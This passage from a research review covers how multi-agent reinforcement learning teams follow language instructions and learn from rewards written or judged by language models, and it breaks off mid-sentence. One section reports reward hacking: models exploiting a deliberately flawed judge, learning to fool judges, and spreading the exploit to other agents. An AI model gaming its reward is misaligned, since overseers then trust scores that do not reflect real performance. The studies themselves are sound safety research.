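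The instruction helped by informing the people. Training on it did not by itself make the agents easier to play with. When the instruction was hidden, the average was 2 points lower than with the plain agent, a gap well within the margin of error. Nobody played with the plain agent after reading a description of its habits, so the study can't show whether any accurate description would have helped as much. InstructRL may still have an advantage, because training on a short instruction makes that instruction a fair description of the agent, while a policy that mixes two kinds of hint is hard to sum up in two sentences. On a seven-point scale, participants gave an average of 6.0 to the statement that the agent's strategy satisfied its instruction.

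The sample is small. If seeing the instruction made no difference, seven losses across two sets of ten games would still split six to one, or more unevenly, about 6 percent of the time. The average scores are stronger evidence in the same direction. They differ by 10.9 points, with standard errors of about 2 and 3. The participants didn't write the instructions. They learned a convention that the researchers had chosen, so they adapted to the agent at least as much as it had adapted to human wishes.

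### When the prior is wrong or comes too late

Hu and Sadigh tuned the wording of their instructions until GPT-3.5 gave exactly the same answers as a hand-written rule. A shorter, more natural wording produced 113 errors for colour and 110 for rank, about 3 percent of the questions. Most of the colour errors came after rank hints, which the shorter wording covers only with the word "otherwise". Agents trained on the flawed colour prior still scored 23.75 when paired with agents trained on the correct one, compared with 23.80 when the latter played among themselves. When the researchers flipped answers at random, scores with the original agents stayed high until 10 to 15 percent of the answers were wrong.

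Even ignoring the instruction altogether lowers the score by only about 2 to 2.6 points when both partners are artificial, probably because they share a starting policy. A plain Q-learning agent, which has never received an instruction, scores 21.9 with the colour agents and 21.1 with the rank agents. But people without the instruction averaged 7.8 with the same instructed agents, so a method that looks robust in tests between agents could fail badly with a human partner.

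The last experiment added the prior to a trained plain agent without training it further. This would be a convenient way to instruct a team, since a new sentence would take effect at once, but it hardly worked. The best setting raised the score from 21.13 to 21.30 with the rank agents and from 21.86 to 22.04 with the colour agents, and the agent's self-play score fell steadily as λ grew. This is probably because the bonus changes the agent's choice but not the underlying Q-values, which are still based on a partner who mixes hints. When the prior is used during training, both partners can adjust to the convention, and following it becomes more valuable.

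### Conventions that nobody has agreed

The people who hadn't seen the instruction had to guess a convention. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models often do this badly, using a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob by switching on a lamp, which has no penalty, or remove a wall so that he sees the animal too, which takes 5 off their shared score. Bob then names the animal, and a correct answer adds 10 while a wrong one subtracts 10. They could score 10 every time if they agreed beforehand on what the lamp means, but without an agreement they do best to remove the wall and score 5.

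In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro used the lit lamp for "cat", and GPT-5.2 read it as "dog". In its reasoning, each model described its own code as the usual or natural one. The models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 percent of the time to about 5 percent, although it had no consistent code to rely on. Newer models aren't reliably better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

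Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a shared text of general coordination principles that doesn't define what the lamp means. With it, the models consistently removed the wall. An instruction about how to play can therefore either name the convention or specify what to do without one. In this game, naming the convention is worth up to 10 points, while the more general instruction is worth 5 but doesn't require anyone to foresee the lamp.

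### Written conventions and human-like partners

Tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, replace the people with artificial stand-ins. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi from a website for enthusiasts, and trained networks to copy the players' moves. Such copies play well only in familiar positions, and the two-player ones scored 0 in 11 and 18 percent of games with themselves. Reinforcement learning then improved the copies, with a penalty for moving away from the copied policy. This method is nearly the same as the PPO version of InstructRL, but uses recorded human play in place of the language model's prior. The finished two-player stand-ins score 0 in at most 0.1 percent of games and average almost 23 points. They still predict a human's exact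 move 63 percent of the time, slightly less often than the copies did.

All the recorded games follow the H-group conventions, a large written collection of Hanabi techniques that players combine as they improve. Researchers can therefore test how much written conventions help a language model play with human-like partners. The leaderboard in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* includes DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that chose each move from a description of the game. With two players, it averaged 5.43 without the conventions and 9.91 with them, far below the 21.04 of off-belief learning, which uses neither human games nor written conventions. Its median was 0 both times, so it lost at least half the games. With three players, it averaged 14.38 without the conventions and 14.62 with them, a negligible difference, though both scores were higher than those of the trained agents in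 that test. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each setting, while the other methods played 1,000. The human-like stand-ins have not yet played with people.

More text in the prompt can also lower scores. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had 17 language models play Hanabi in teams of identical copies. A longer prompt added strategy advice, a list of what each card could still be, and a procedure for reasoning about probabilities. It raised the scores of most reasoning models, by about 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered the scores of all but one of the models without extended reasoning, by 4.1 points for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Because the prompt added several things at once, the drop can't be attributed to the strategy advice alone. The best models reached 15 to 18 points, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. The scoring was also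 more lenient than in the other studies, because a team that ran out of lives kept its points.

Late 2026 models do much better at Hanabi when they write a program to play it instead of choosing every move themselves. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents two hours to write a policy and improve it by self-play. In some runs, the agents also received the beginners' level of the H-group conventions, with worked examples. They tested the programs with the challenge's two-player stand-ins and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a hand-written program set to the same conventions. The table gives average scores.

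| Policy | With the human stand-ins | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra, no conventions given | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra, conventions given | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by the GPT-6 Astra program | 21.8 | 22.0 |

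An instruction about how to play is useful only to the extent that it describes how the partner plays. The written conventions raised these two models' scores by 5 to 8 points with a partner that follows exactly those conventions. They made little consistent difference with the stand-ins, which have learned from players who mix many techniques. Of the four models that Chirra and colleagues tested with the stand-ins, two scored higher when given the conventions and two scored lower.

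The models already knew the beginners' conventions well without being told them, earning 83 to 89 percent of the points for recall when Chirra and colleagues quizzed them. This may help explain why all four models' uninstructed programs scored higher with the bot than off-belief learning did, with three scoring more than twice as high.

The network in the last row returns to the idea behind InstructRL. It learns by self-play, with an added loss

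−λ · log π(a_code | h)

where a_code is the move that the program would make after the same history h. With λ at 0.2, the network keeps the program's convention and improves on its play. It scores 24.3 in self-play, against 21.5 for the program, and does better with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with itself. A program is a much richer prior than a table of yes-or-no answers, because it can take account of the whole game so far. Turning the conventions into code also means that training needs no language model. Chirra and colleagues warn that results with bots don't establish safe or effective coordination with people, and no one has yet repeated Hu and Sadigh's ten-person test with these agents.

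### Setting the style of a football team

A Hanabi convention specifies which move should follow which hint, so a program can check whether the agents keep to it. A football coach's instructions are seldom so precise. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies instructions such as "Balance offensive creativity with defensive discipline to secure control over the game." No simple rule can determine whether a team has done this, yet training usually depends on such a rule to reward the agents for carrying out the instruction. Human judges or expert demonstrations could replace the rule, but they would take a lot of labour.

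Sun and colleagues, mainly at the games company Tencent, avoid the problem by training a team to respond to numbers that describe a style, and separately training a network to turn sentences into those numbers. The football policy receives only the numbers, and neither part requires anyone to judge whether the team obeyed.

The numbers cover ten aspects of play: winning, scoring, not conceding, holding the ball, gaining possession, passing, the spacing between players, how far forward the team stands, and the types of shot and movement. The first eight range from 0 to 1, and switches turn the types of shot and movement on or off. Each number changes the reward. For example, the one for conceding sets the penalty when the other side scores. All the players share these rewards. Before each training match, a program draws a new set of numbers ω, and the policy π(a | s, ω) receives ω along with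 the game state s. A single network learns many styles this way, so a coach can change the style without retraining the network.

There are far too many combinations to practise them all equally. Sun and colleagues choose which ones to practise by entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its choices over the available actions. It is zero if the agent always makes the same choice in a given situation, and highest if all actions are equally likely. For each parameter, the program draws the value v with probability

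P(v) ∝ exp(H_max − H(v))

where H(v) is the average entropy when the parameter has that value, and H_max is the highest such average. A value with an entropy of 1 therefore comes up 2.7 times as often as one with an entropy of 2. The reasoning is that falling entropy indicates a style the team is learning, whereas persistently high entropy suggests a combination that doesn't add up to a way of playing. In a test of training efficiency, the method earned an average return of 3.50 across styles, against 1.81 when all values were equally likely. It has a bias, however. Precise actions such as scoring have low entropy, so training leans towards styles that win matches, and a legitimate but loose style gets less practice.

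Sun and colleagues measured the effect of each parameter by setting it to 0 and then to 1 while holding the others at fixed middle or default values. They ran 1,000 matches for each setting.

| Parameter | What they counted per match | At 0 | At 1 | Matches won at 0 | Matches won at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | goals scored | 1.4 | 3.6 | 34% | 59% |
| Not conceding | goals conceded | 10.9 | 1.0 | 22% | 54% |
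| Passing | passes | 131 | 150 | 50% | 47% |
| Spacing | passes | 163 | 118 | 50% | 33% |
| Forward position | goals conceded | 1.1 | 8.5 | 28% | 31% |

The parameters work, but they aren't independent. Players who stand close together pass more than players who earn extra reward for passing. An interpreter told to make the team "pass more" therefore gets a larger effect by moving the players closer together than by using the passing parameter. Following instructions also reduces wins by amounts that vary greatly. A preference for passing lowers the share of matches won by 3 percentage points, whereas an extreme position at either end of the pitch leaves the team winning fewer than a third of its matches.

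The interpreter is built on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small frozen language model. It encodes the instruction, from which a trainable layer computes a first value Yᵢ for each parameter. It also encodes a fixed description of the behaviour that the parameter controls, and a second small network turns this description into a scale γᵢ and a shift βᵢ. The output is

ωᵢ = γᵢ·Yᵢ + βᵢ

Removing the scale and shift raises the average error from 0.671 to 0.752. Three earlier designs have errors of 0.751, 0.923 and 0.992. A language model six times the size lowers the error to 0.629 but takes 0.79 seconds per instruction instead of 0.09.

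These errors can be used to rank the designs, but they don't show how accurate any of them is, because neither the paper nor its appendix states the unit. The parameters run from 0 to 1, so an interpreter that always answered 0.5 would be off by at most 0.5 on each. An average error of 0.671 on that scale would be worse than ignoring the instruction. The figure may instead be a sum over several parameters, or it may use the coarser scale of degrees from which the labels came.

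The labels are based on a language model's ratings. GPT-4 wrote some 8,600 instructions from examples of six tactics. DeepSeek-R1 then rated how strongly each instruction called for each behaviour, and a program converted these ratings into parameters. GPT-4 checked the results, and human experts reviewed a tenth of them, along with those that had failed the check. The interpreter therefore learned to match DeepSeek-R1's reading of football instructions written by GPT-4. Coaches and players might use different words, or mean something else by the same ones.

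Sun and colleagues tested the complete system on 30 instructions for each of the six tactics, with ten matches per instruction against opponents with random styles. They compared the match statistics with what each tactic should look like, rather than applying a success test.

- Positive attack and all-out attack both produced more goals and shots than balanced play. All-out attack also let in more goals and won less often.
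- Counter-attack put the team in a deeper position and led to more draws.
- "Park the bus", an extreme form of defence, packed the players together and ended in a draw very often.
- Tiki-taka, a style based on short passes, had the most passes and the largest share of possession.

These differences are in the right direction and show that the system can tell six broad tactics apart, but they don't show how well it follows any one instruction. Thirty different sentences about tiki-taka could all produce the same average tiki-taka without making the statistics look worse. A sentence with a condition, such as "press high until we score", would be a stricter test, since a single set of numbers can't express the "until". It also can't express an instruction for one defender to stay back while the rest attack, because the same style applies to the whole team.

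Sun and colleagues also had three general language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, choose the parameters for the same instructions. They report that their interpreter came closer to the intended styles but won fewer matches than most of these models. Winning less often isn't necessarily a defect, because the wish to win is one of the ten parameters. In the training labels for "park the bus", the values for winning and scoring are very low, so a team that follows the instruction faithfully has less reason to look for a goal. But a coach who gives that instruction presumably wants to protect a result, and may not mean for the team to care less about it.

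## Turning a written goal or rule into a training signal

Researchers can use a language model to produce the training signal. The model can judge or write a reward for the whole team, assign credit to each agent, or turn a written rule into a penalty. Sun and colleagues instead translated a sentence into preset style parameters.

### Judging behaviour against a description

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues used GPT-3 as the reward function for an agent that was learning to negotiate. Alice and Bob have to divide some books, hats and balls, which they value differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The user wants Alice to bargain in a particular style, such as "versatile" or "stubborn", which is easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula. After each negotiation, a program builds a prompt from four pieces of text:

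1. a description of the task
2. the user's objective, given as three example negotiations, each with a "yes" or "no" and a short explanation
3. the negotiation that has just ended
4. a question asking whether Alice negotiated in the desired style

The program turns the answer "yes" into a reward of 1 and "no" into 0. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then use these rewards.

Kwon and colleagues had exact definitions of four styles, which they withheld from GPT-3 so that they could check its answers. For example, Alice is versatile if she never repeats a proposal. GPT-3's labels were 90 percent accurate during training, compared with 50 percent for a conventional classifier trained on the same three examples. Agents trained on GPT-3's labels showed the intended style 80 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for agents trained on the true definitions and 33 percent for those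 trained on the classifier's labels. Ten people also chose their own styles, including "polite" and "ambitious", and labelled three examples each. On a five-point scale for matching the style, they gave the resulting agents an average of 3.7, compared with 1.6 for agents trained with the labels reversed.

Only Alice learned in these experiments, while Bob was a fixed partner. If a whole team learned from this kind of signal, the agents would get a single "yes" or "no" for all their moves over as many as 100 steps, and they couldn't tell whose moves had led to it.

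### Writing the reward as a program

A judge has to read every episode, whereas a model that writes a reward function does so before training starts. *CRAFT* (2025), a system for teams of robots, prompts a language model to write code for a reward whose total never exceeds 1, and the prompt specifies that the reward is for a team. First attempts often need correction. In Eureka, the best-known method of this kind, the model writes a reward, a program trains an agent on it, and the model revises the code using statistics from the training run.

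*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) shows that such statistics can miss flaws in a team's reward. It uses the Overcooked layout Forced Coordination, in which a counter separates two chefs, so one has to pass onions and dishes to the other, who cooks. The team earns 20 points for delivering a soup with three onions. Because agents rarely manage this by chance, the simulator also gives points for intermediate steps, including 3 for putting an ingredient into a pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup.

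This human-written reward has two faults. Chefs get 5 points for picking up a soup even if it is missing onions. Only the chef who performs a step gets the points, so passing onions to another chef earns nothing. Agents trained on this reward delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All 407 were worthless, and 386 contained only one onion.

Urgun and Gungor wrote a program that detects such faults. It replays a recorded moment twice, once with a chef acting and once with the chef standing still, and compares the rewards. Picking up a worthless soup earned 5 more than standing still. GPT-6.1 Sol received these measurements and revised the reward code. After its first revision penalised worthless soups, the chefs stopped making them but delivered nothing. Once the reward also gave both chefs credit for useful ingredients, the team scored 110.7 in a trial run. The final version, which also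 rewards the supplier when the cook picks up a valid soup, scored 128.7.

Urgun and Gungor then trained new agents on the finished rewards. The table gives the agents' average scores over five training runs in two kitchens and in a foraging game, where two agents have to collect food together.

| Training reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
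| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Written by people, shared between the agents | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Language model, following Eureka's procedure | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| Language model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Language model with tools and the measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

The last row is the best throughout, but some of its leads are uncertain. In Forced Coordination, the 95 percent interval for its gain over the human-written reward runs from −9 to +50 points. With twice as much training, the Eureka procedure reached 163, compared with 168 for the version with measurements. Each method also had only one attempt at designing a reward for each task, so the five runs show how reliably agents learn from a given reward, but not how reliably the model writes a good one.

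In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) had a language model write one reward program for a family of tasks, then used it to train new agents on tasks the model had not seen. In a simulated battle of ten marines against eleven, the new reward raised the win rate from 27 to 96 percent. In battles with ten random units on each side, it raised the win rate from 75 to 84 percent, whereas a reward written with a procedure based on Eureka lowered it to 71 percent. Scores in two unseen kitchens rose by 58 and 52 percent. These gains may be overstated, because the built-in reward stayed at full strength throughout training, while the simulator's reference settings phase it out.

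In both studies, the goal was already defined as a score, which the researchers used to choose among the model's programs. The results show that language models can write intermediate rewards that help a team reach a goal someone has already formalised. When a person tells a team to "guard more", the model must also work out what the goal is, and there may be no score to check its answer against.

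### Deciding who deserves the credit

The reward that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote for Forced Coordination gives the cook 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5 when the cook adds a useful ingredient. Urgun and Gungor tried giving all 6 points to the cook. The team still received 6 points per useful ingredient, but its score fell from about 68 to 0.4 because the supplier mostly stopped passing ingredients. This happens only if agents learn from separate rewards. If they all learn from the team's total, moving points between them changes nothing, but each agent then has to work out which of its actions helped.

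*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to work out a separate reward for each agent. Suppose two robots each have to reach their own switch, and in one step robot A moves closer to its switch while robot B moves away from its own. A judge that compares the whole team's situation before and after the step can give only one answer, and any answer misleads or fails to inform at least one robot.

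| Judgement | Signal to A, which moved closer | Signal to B, which moved away |
|---|---|---|
| Team is better off after the step | reward | reward |
| Team was better off before the step | penalty | penalty |
| No difference for the team | none | none |
| Separate judgement for each robot | reward | penalty |

The language model therefore receives a description of the task and the team's goal, and ranks pairs of states separately from each agent's point of view. For each agent i, the method then fits a scoring model σᵢ to the rankings. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores, the probability that state s′ ranks above state s is

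P(s′ above s) = exp(σᵢ(s′)) / [exp(σᵢ(s′)) + exp(σᵢ(s))]

and the agent's reward for moving from s to s′ is the difference σᵢ(s′) − σᵢ(s). Apart from discounting, these differences cancel if the agent ends up back where it started, so it can't collect reward by stepping towards the switch and away again. The scoring model also saves calls to the language model, since it can score states during training by itself.

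Contradictory rankings weaken this reward more than they distort it. If the language model ranks a pair correctly with probability p, the fitted difference approaches ln(p/(1 − p)). That is 1.39 at 80 percent accuracy, 0.85 at 70 percent, and 0 when the answers are random. Lin, Shi and colleagues tested rankings with 70 and 80 percent accuracy and used four queries to reduce the effect of errors. With four independent answers at 70 percent accuracy, the wrong answer wins a majority only 8 percent of the time, while 26 percent of pairs end in a tie and yield almost no reward. But a language model that misinterprets the task is likely to give the same wrong answer all four times, so repeating the question doesn't help in that case.

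Lin, Shi and colleagues tested their agents on Two-Switch, a rescue task called Victim-Rubble, and Pistonball, in which a row of pistons has to roll a ball to one side. The baselines were MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic, and two value-splitting methods, QMIX and VDN. The results, reported mostly as learning curves, show their agents learning faster and earning higher returns than the baselines. Some of this advantage may come from having feedback at every step in tasks where the team's own reward is rare, rather than from dividing the credit correctly.

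*Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to divide a reward given at the end of an episode among the steps that led to it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses language models as critics and releases a dataset for training teams offline. If the agents are themselves language models, the feedback can stay as text instead of being converted to a number.

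### Turning a rule into a cost

Some instructions limit how a team may pursue its goal, such as "keep left unless overtaking". Researchers usually express such a limit as a cost function, a formula that adds up violations, and require the expected total to stay within a budget d. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, introduce SMALL, a method that replaces the hand-written formula with one derived from text.

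1. A language model condenses the rule into one plain sentence.
2. A version of BERT turns this sentence into a vector. Before the agents train, Wang, Fang and colleagues adjust the encoder with sets of three rules, moving a rule's vector closer to that of a similar rule and away from that of an unrelated one.
3. A hand-written program describes what each agent observes, for instance that a hazard lies 3 metres to the north, and the encoder turns the description into a second vector.
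4. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the rule and the description and decides whether the agent is breaking the rule.

The predicted cost for agent i at time t is

ĉᵢ = vᵢ · max(0, dᵢ)

where vᵢ is 1 if the small model reports a violation and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is a score that rises with the similarity of the two vectors. An agent near a vase should therefore incur no cost under a rule about lava. The similarity score measures how relevant the situation is to the rule, not how much harm the violation does. Driving through the middle of a hazard and clipping its edge could cost the same if their descriptions are equally close to the wording of the rule.

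The agents receive the rule's vector as an input and learn to maximise

J_r − λ·J_c

where J_r is the expected task return and J_c the expected sum of all the agents' predicted costs. As in InstructRL, λ sets the price of obedience. In the usual form of this technique, λ rises while the team exceeds its budget and falls when it doesn't, so nobody has to guess its value. Each rule holds for a whole episode, which avoids the interference that arises when a new instruction changes the reward midway.

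Wang, Fang and colleagues also built a benchmark, LaMaSafe, with three kinds of task. In the first, two agents in a grid world look for coloured balls while avoiding lava, water or grass, depending on the rule. In the second, simulated robots must reach moving targets without touching hazards, vases or each other. In the third, five learning cars share a motorway with five others under rules from the UK Highway Code. The environments count the true violations, but the agents never receive these counts during training.

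SMALL reduced violations in all three environments. Its task rewards were mostly similar to the baselines', but about 10 to 15 percent lower in some driving tasks. Wang, Fang and colleagues give exact figures for two four-legged robots on the easiest layout of the second task, where they also tested the method with parts removed.

| Method | Task reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, a standard method for teams, without a cost | 12.5 | 22.4 |
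| SMALL added to HAPPO | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL with a random vector in place of the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL without adjusting the encoder | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| SMALL without the program that tidies descriptions | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| SMALL with similarity alone as the cost | 5.1 | 4.8 |

SMALL cut violations by about three quarters with a small loss of reward. The random vector removed this benefit, so the agents depend on what the rule means. With similarity alone, the agents became too cautious, presumably because being near a hazard already resembles the rule about it.

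The comparison is easier than it looks because the baselines receive the rule's vector but no penalty for breaking the rule. A team trained with a hand-written penalty would be a more demanding comparison, since it would show how much is lost by deriving the penalty from text.

Wang, Fang and colleagues say that SMALL offers no formal safety guarantee. The robots in the table still broke the rules, and even a team that met its budget would do so only on average and only as measured by the predicted cost. If Qwen3-0.6B consistently fails to detect one kind of collision, the agents aren't penalized for it. The researchers suggest adding safeguards that block dangerous actions while the agents are running. The paper's rules also concern single agents and pairs, so nobody yet knows how well the method handles a rule about the group, such as a limit on how many robots may enter a corridor.

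### Will written goals replace reward engineering?

Su, Sun and Yu argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) that writing reward functions by hand for teams is becoming obsolete. They describe an engineer who spends weeks tuning rewards for furniture-building robots, then finds them picking up and dropping the same screw for points. They think people should instead state the objective in words and leave the reward to a language model. Their reasons are that words preserve more of what a person means than a weighted sum does, that a model can revise the reward when behaviour goes wrong, and that people can read and approve an objective written in plain language.

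Most of the evidence that Su and colleagues cite comes from single agents. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated robotics tasks, and another system, Text2Reward, succeeded more than 94 percent of the time on new movement tasks. In *GARDEN*, Urgun classes both as single-agent methods. Su and colleagues also cite DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason from rewards for answers that a program could check, but they acknowledge that this is not multi-agent learning. They also acknowledge the overall lack of multi-agent evidence and propose five experiments to provide it, but run none of them. Research on training language models by reinforcement learning also mostly concerns single agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys ways to assign credit in such training, and 4 of the 56 core methods it covers are for several agents.

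The kitchen and battle results test part of the argument and support a weaker version of it. Language models wrote better team rewards than people had, sometimes much better. But in Forced Coordination, Eureka's procedure only matched the human-written reward, and a more capable setup with tools did worse until people supplied measurements designed for that kitchen. People's engineering work shifted from writing the reward to building tests that expose its faults.

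Readable goals are also less of a safeguard than Su and colleagues suggest. "Reward a chef for picking up a cooked soup" sounds sensible, and a reviewer would probably have approved it, but the rule it describes led to 407 worthless soups. Su and colleagues themselves list ambiguity as an open problem, since "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping.

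### What agents learn from a mistaken judge

A judge that is right 90 percent of the time may still be a poor reward, because agents learn to repeat the behaviour it overrates, which makes its mistakes more common. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving a language-model judge a known flaw. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and added 0.5 to an answer's score whenever it had an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the flaw. The judge's score kept rising, while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. The model began exploiting the flaw anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a short trial can miss it.

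| Training of Qwen3-4B | Following instructions | Answering health questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Judge without the added flaw | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Judge that favours self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

In both tests, the model did worse after training with the flawed judge than with no training. The model found a flaw sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training on the task then made the feature more common. In the two settings where the model did not exploit the flaw, the favoured features were probably too rare in its answers for it to discover the bonus.

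Testing a judge on a fixed set of examples doesn't reliably show whether models trained with it will learn to exploit it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that answer at once with judges that reason first. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge agreed about equally well with a stronger reference judge. But models trained with the judges that answer at once scored higher and higher with those judges and eventually lower with the reference judge. Models trained with reasoning judges scored high with the reference judge too, but partly because they had learned to fool both. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that how often a model already produces a flaw is a better predictor of whether training will exploit that flaw than the judge's accuracy is. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking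 in Language Model Agents*, found that in small text-based worlds, more training on the same reward widened the gap between the reward agents received and the one their designers intended.

These four studies train single language models, but the worthless soups show that a cooperating team can exploit a flawed reward just as thoroughly. Reward exploitation may also spread between agents. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that small models trained to exploit a reward led stronger models to do the same, through shared code and memory.

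The tests of noisy rankings by Lin, Shi and colleagues cover the easier case, because random errors partly cancel out over repeated queries, whereas agents can learn a consistent error. Detecting a consistent error requires a measure that the agents don't train on, such as the true violation counts in LaMaSafe or the number of valid soups. A person who asks for "polite" bargaining or a "creative" attack has no such count and would have to watch what the agents do.

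## Following instructions that interrupt the task

People often give a team instructions while it is working, and an instruction such as "don't use the left cutting board" may apply for only part of the task. Lin and colleagues tried the obvious way to train agents for this, which is to change their reward whenever an instruction is active. One team ignored almost every instruction, and another almost stopped cooking. Both failures result from how agents estimate future reward.

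### Winning and obeying

Training an agent to win can conflict with training it to follow orders. Xu, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, studied this conflict in MiniRTS, the strategy game with typed orders. They wanted an agent that plays well but also follows poor orders, such as "retreat" when only a few enemies remain. An agent that is given random commands during training and rewarded for winning tends to learn to ignore the commands, because they usually make winning harder.

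Xu and colleagues therefore left commands out of the reinforcement learning. Their method, RED, alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent plays without commands and learns to win. In the second, it imitates recordings of people who were following commands, along with its own winning games. The aim is to win as often as possible while keeping

−E[log π(a | o, c)] ≤ δ

where the average runs over the human recordings, and a is what the person did after observing o and reading command c. The limit δ leaves some slack because the people often played badly.

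The supplement to *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* gives the percentage of games won with three kinds of commands. The good commands come from a script that has information about the enemy's army and orders the units that beat it.

| Training | Good commands | No commands | Random commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 89.3 | 57.5 | 53.3 |
| Two policies, one for commands and one for free play | 78.7 | 57.5 | 12.3 |
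| Reinforcement learning and imitation at the same time | 90.2 | 51.8 | 32.3 |
| RED, alternating between the two | 92.6 | 57.8 | 29.8 |

The agent in the first row seems to have treated commands as advice. Good commands raised its win rate by 32 points, but random ones lowered it by only 4. An obedient agent should lose often under random commands, as the other three did, although an agent that plays poorly would too. Human judgements help distinguish obedience from poor play. Thirty volunteers played with the agents, voted RED's the most obedient and won much more often with it. RED's actions differed most from the recorded human actions on commands like "attack" and "defend", which people can carry out in many ways, and least on "stop".

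### How an instruction affects the moves before it

Lin and colleagues, by contrast, let instructions come and go while a team learns from reward. Suppose an agent has the history h and is working under c, which can be an instruction or the absence of one. At each step, a different instruction c′ replaces c with probability p. Leaving aside other sources of chance, the value equation becomes

V(h, c) = r_c + γ · [(1 − p) · V(h′, c) + p · V(h′, c′)]

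where r_c is the reward under c and h′ is the history one step later. The last term couples the two values. What a situation is worth without an instruction now depends partly on what it would be worth with one.

Take a chef who earns 1 for chopping at the left cutting board, with a discount factor of 0.9. The future from there is worth 10 if nobody speaks and −5 if somebody bans the board. If the ban arrives during this step, the learning target is

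1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5

and otherwise it is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the ban arrives one time in five, the targets average 7.3. Now suppose the chef could do something else that earns nothing at once but leads to a future worth 9 in either case. The target for that action is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Chopping is the better choice if bans never come, but once they come more than about one time in seven, the chef learns to stay away from the board even when it is free to use it.

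This problem arose in Lin and colleagues' kitchen, a version of Overcooked. The agents have to chop lettuce and tomato, blend them with peas, bake the mixture and deliver it. A delivery earns 200 points and each intermediate step earns 10, but every choice that breaks an active instruction loses 50. The naively trained agents avoided the tomato and the left cutting board all the time, so they couldn't finish the dish. An agent that always obeyed would never be penalized, but these agents choose some actions at random to explore, which probably kept the expected penalty from a ban high.

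A bonus for following instructions can also make agents worse at their ordinary task. When Lin and colleagues gave extra reward for following "get me the tomato", the agents overprioritized the tomato instead of dividing the ingredients among themselves.

In box pushing, the influence ran the other way. Two robots can earn 300 points by pushing a large box together, or 10 for a small box that one of them can push alone, and the episode ends when any box reaches the goal. Suppose someone tells them to go to the small boxes. A robot could disobey five times, losing 50 points each time, help push the large box and still finish with 50, compared with 10 for obeying. If the instruction may soon end, its estimated value also includes the reward for the large box, which the robots could push afterwards. This probably explains why the naively trained robots so rarely complied.

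The naive estimates may be accurate forecasts, because agents in this training do receive the rewards and penalties. But people meant the penalty to affect behaviour only while the instruction was active, and the agents weigh it against the task at every moment, even when nobody has given an instruction.

### Removing the coupling

Lin and colleagues' method is called Macro-Action Value Correction for Instruction Compliance, or MAVIC. It works as follows.

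1. Sentences with the same intent form an instruction class with its own reward function R_c. For example, the class for avoiding the right cutting board has 15 training phrases, including "the right cutting board is mine" and "use the left knife instead".
2. Each agent's network receives the sentence's vector, from a frozen BERT encoder, together with the agent's observations.
3. When an instruction arrives, it forces the agent to end its current macro-action early and choose again. A chef on the way to a banned board therefore doesn't have to finish the trip first.
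4. At that boundary, the training program adds a correction to the reward.

If the macro-action has lasted τ steps, the correction is

γ^τ · [V(h′, c) − V(h′, c′)]

It adds what the new situation would have been worth under the old instruction and subtracts what it is worth under the new one. The critic takes the instruction as an input, so the program can evaluate the same history under both. Ordinary learning then adds γ^τ · V(h′, c′), the value under the new instruction, which cancels the subtracted term. What remains is

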